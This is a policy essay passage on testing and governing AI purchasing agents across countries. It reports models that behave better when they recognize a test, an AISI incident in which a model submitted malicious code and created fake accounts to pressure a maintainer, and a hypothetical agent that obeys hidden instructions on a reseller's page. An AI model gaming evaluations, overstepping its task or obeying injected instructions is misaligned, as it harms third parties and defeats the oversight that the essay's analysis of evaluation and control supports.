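Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one in 100 real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. A laboratory that ran 300 tests would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation if the agent recognized none of them. If the agent recognized nine out of ten, that chance would fall to 26 percent, and the laboratory would need about 3,000 tests to raise it back to 95 percent.

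AISI's July test shows how hard such results are to interpret. The institute was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, so it gave them open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behavior. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

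In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person, which counts against the explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of an exercise. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful, so a written exam on the rules would have revealed little about how it behaved.

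Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested. The models may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they detected the test. The replay alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed, and a regulator who saw only the lower attack rate would probably be too confident in the models' safety. Results obtained with filters turned off also don't show how often the public versions of these models would attack.

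A behavior standard can avoid part of this problem by not relying on the model. If a user sets a limit of 80 euros, the payment provider can refuse anything above it, whatever the agent tries to do. A laboratory can test that limit almost as it would test a transponder. The deployer's servers can also record every purchase, whether or not the agent reports it.

Other rules can apply to the company. A standard could require it to keep records for a year, stop a faulty agent within an hour, report serious incidents and repeat its tests after each major change. An auditor can check most of these requirements from documents and drills, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators.

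Some conduct still depends on the model itself, such as whether it deceives a seller or follows instructions hidden on a web page. For rules on such conduct, testers should report the exact model version, the tools it had, the date of the test, and how many times the model mentioned being tested. They should also keep some tasks secret and replace them often. States could then treat the result as an estimate that goes out of date, rather than as approval of every later version.

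### Who can examine the models

Much of the best evidence comes from evaluators to whom the companies have chosen to give access. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". One such study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part, which left less evidence of what those models would have done. One of the two was an unreleased version that only Anthropic could have supplied.

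Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

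Such access reveals what no customer can see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw text of the models' reasoning. The assessment window lasted four weeks, during which an agent that changed weekly would go through four versions.

No treaty entitles Kenya to such access or to the unredacted results. Its officials could still check a good deal from outside:

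- They can verify an agent's signature and find out whether the registry behind it responds.
- They can buy an agent service like any other customer, give it test purchases, and see whether it discloses that it is software and respects spending limits.
- They can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and test it on their own or rented computers. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.
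- They can search the logs of government websites for suspicious requests.

A state limited to testing public products could not examine models that a company uses only internally, and its tests would have revealed nothing about the Medicare agent. It would also struggle to confirm that the version a company serves to Kenyan users is the one an evaluator examined in California. The state needs results that name the version, and a promise from the company to announce when that version changes.

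A laboratory shared by several states could also ask for access on their behalf, though a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decline.

### One purchase in three states

An example with three states illustrates the consequences of unequal capacity. State A has a registry and a testing body. The agreed standard requires companies to keep purchase records for a year, but state B has filed an exception that lets them delete records after seven days. State C has no authority for agents and has filed nothing.

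An employer in state A asks its agent to buy forty concert tickets for at most 80 euros each, and its payment provider limits total spending to 3,200 euros. A seller in state B charges 75 euros and allows thirty tickets per customer name. The agent buys thirty for 2,250 euros, then contacts a reseller in state C about the other ten. The reseller's page contains hidden instructions to buy more tickets from the seller in B under invented names and send them to the reseller. The agent obeys and buys twelve for 900 euros before the payment limit stops it.

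**Identification** works between A and B because the seller can check the agent's credential with A's registry and learn which company deployed it. B's exception on logging does not affect this step. In C, the reseller has a web domain and a valid signature, but nobody has verified who runs the business.

Messages, including the hidden instructions, pass intact between all three countries because the software came with the protocol and worked without help from C's government.

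**Conduct** failed even though A had tested the agent. The testing body had examined a version from the previous month, and none of its tests contained this trick. The payment limit, which did not depend on the model, kept the loss to 900 euros.

**Incident reporting** begins on day twenty, when the employer notices the extra charges. The deployer informs A's authority, which contacts B. The seller has already deleted its records, as B allows, but the deployer knew of B's exception from the public register and had kept a signed receipt for every order. B's authority can use the receipts to identify the twelve tickets and have the seller cancel them. In C, there is nobody to notify, and although A can block the reseller's domain, the reseller can register another.

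| Layer | With B's filed exception | With C's missing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Works | Shows a domain but no verified company |
| Messages | Work | Work |
| Conduct | Seller's rules apply, but its records soon disappear | No local rules or tests for agents |
| Incident reporting | Works if the deployer keeps records | Fails |

The logging standard can still work with B's exception because the seller and the deployer normally both record each sale. If A had filed the same exception and its deployer had used it, both sets of records could have been gone by day twenty. Negotiators could let a state shorten the retention period for sellers but still require every deployer to keep its own records for the full period. Identification has no such backup, so if B had filed an exception that let its sellers ignore agents' credentials, the seller would not have known which deployer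 to contact.

C's failure to disclose that it had no authority for agents did more damage than its poverty. A one-page notice would have cost it almost nothing, and the deployer could then have programmed its agents to ask a person before acting on any request from a business in C. Some honest resellers there would have lost sales because of the extra step, which gives C a reason to appoint a contact point and start verifying businesses when it can.

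### A pilot with planted faults

States could turn this case into a drill. Volunteers would include sellers and countries like A, B and C. Organizers would plant faults such as hidden instructions, stolen credentials and missing records, without telling the authorities when. They would measure how long it took someone to notice each fault, warn the other country and name the responsible company.

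Countries without an authority would change nothing at first. At a randomly chosen date, each would publish a notice of what it cannot do and appoint one person to receive warnings. If tracing and warning times then fell nearly to those of countries with full registries, requiring states to declare their gaps would be worthwhile long before every state had inspectors. If the times hardly changed, poor states would need working institutions before their declarations could help anyone abroad.

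The pilot should also compare announced tests with ordinary purchases. Agents would perform the same tasks in both, and the organizers would count broken rules and any mention of a test. To distinguish a 2 percent violation rate from a 1 percent rate, they would need about 2,300 tasks in each group, which is feasible if the tickets are cheap.

Those running the drills should leave safety filters on and confine the agents to the participating sellers. A drill that harmed someone outside it would quickly lose the support of the governments involved. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI changed its evaluation protocols after July.

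If agents broke the rules about equally often in announced tests and ordinary purchases, one state could reasonably accept another's test results for the same version. If they behaved much worse in ordinary purchases, states should not recognize certificates based on announced tests, no matter how well equipped the issuing laboratory is.
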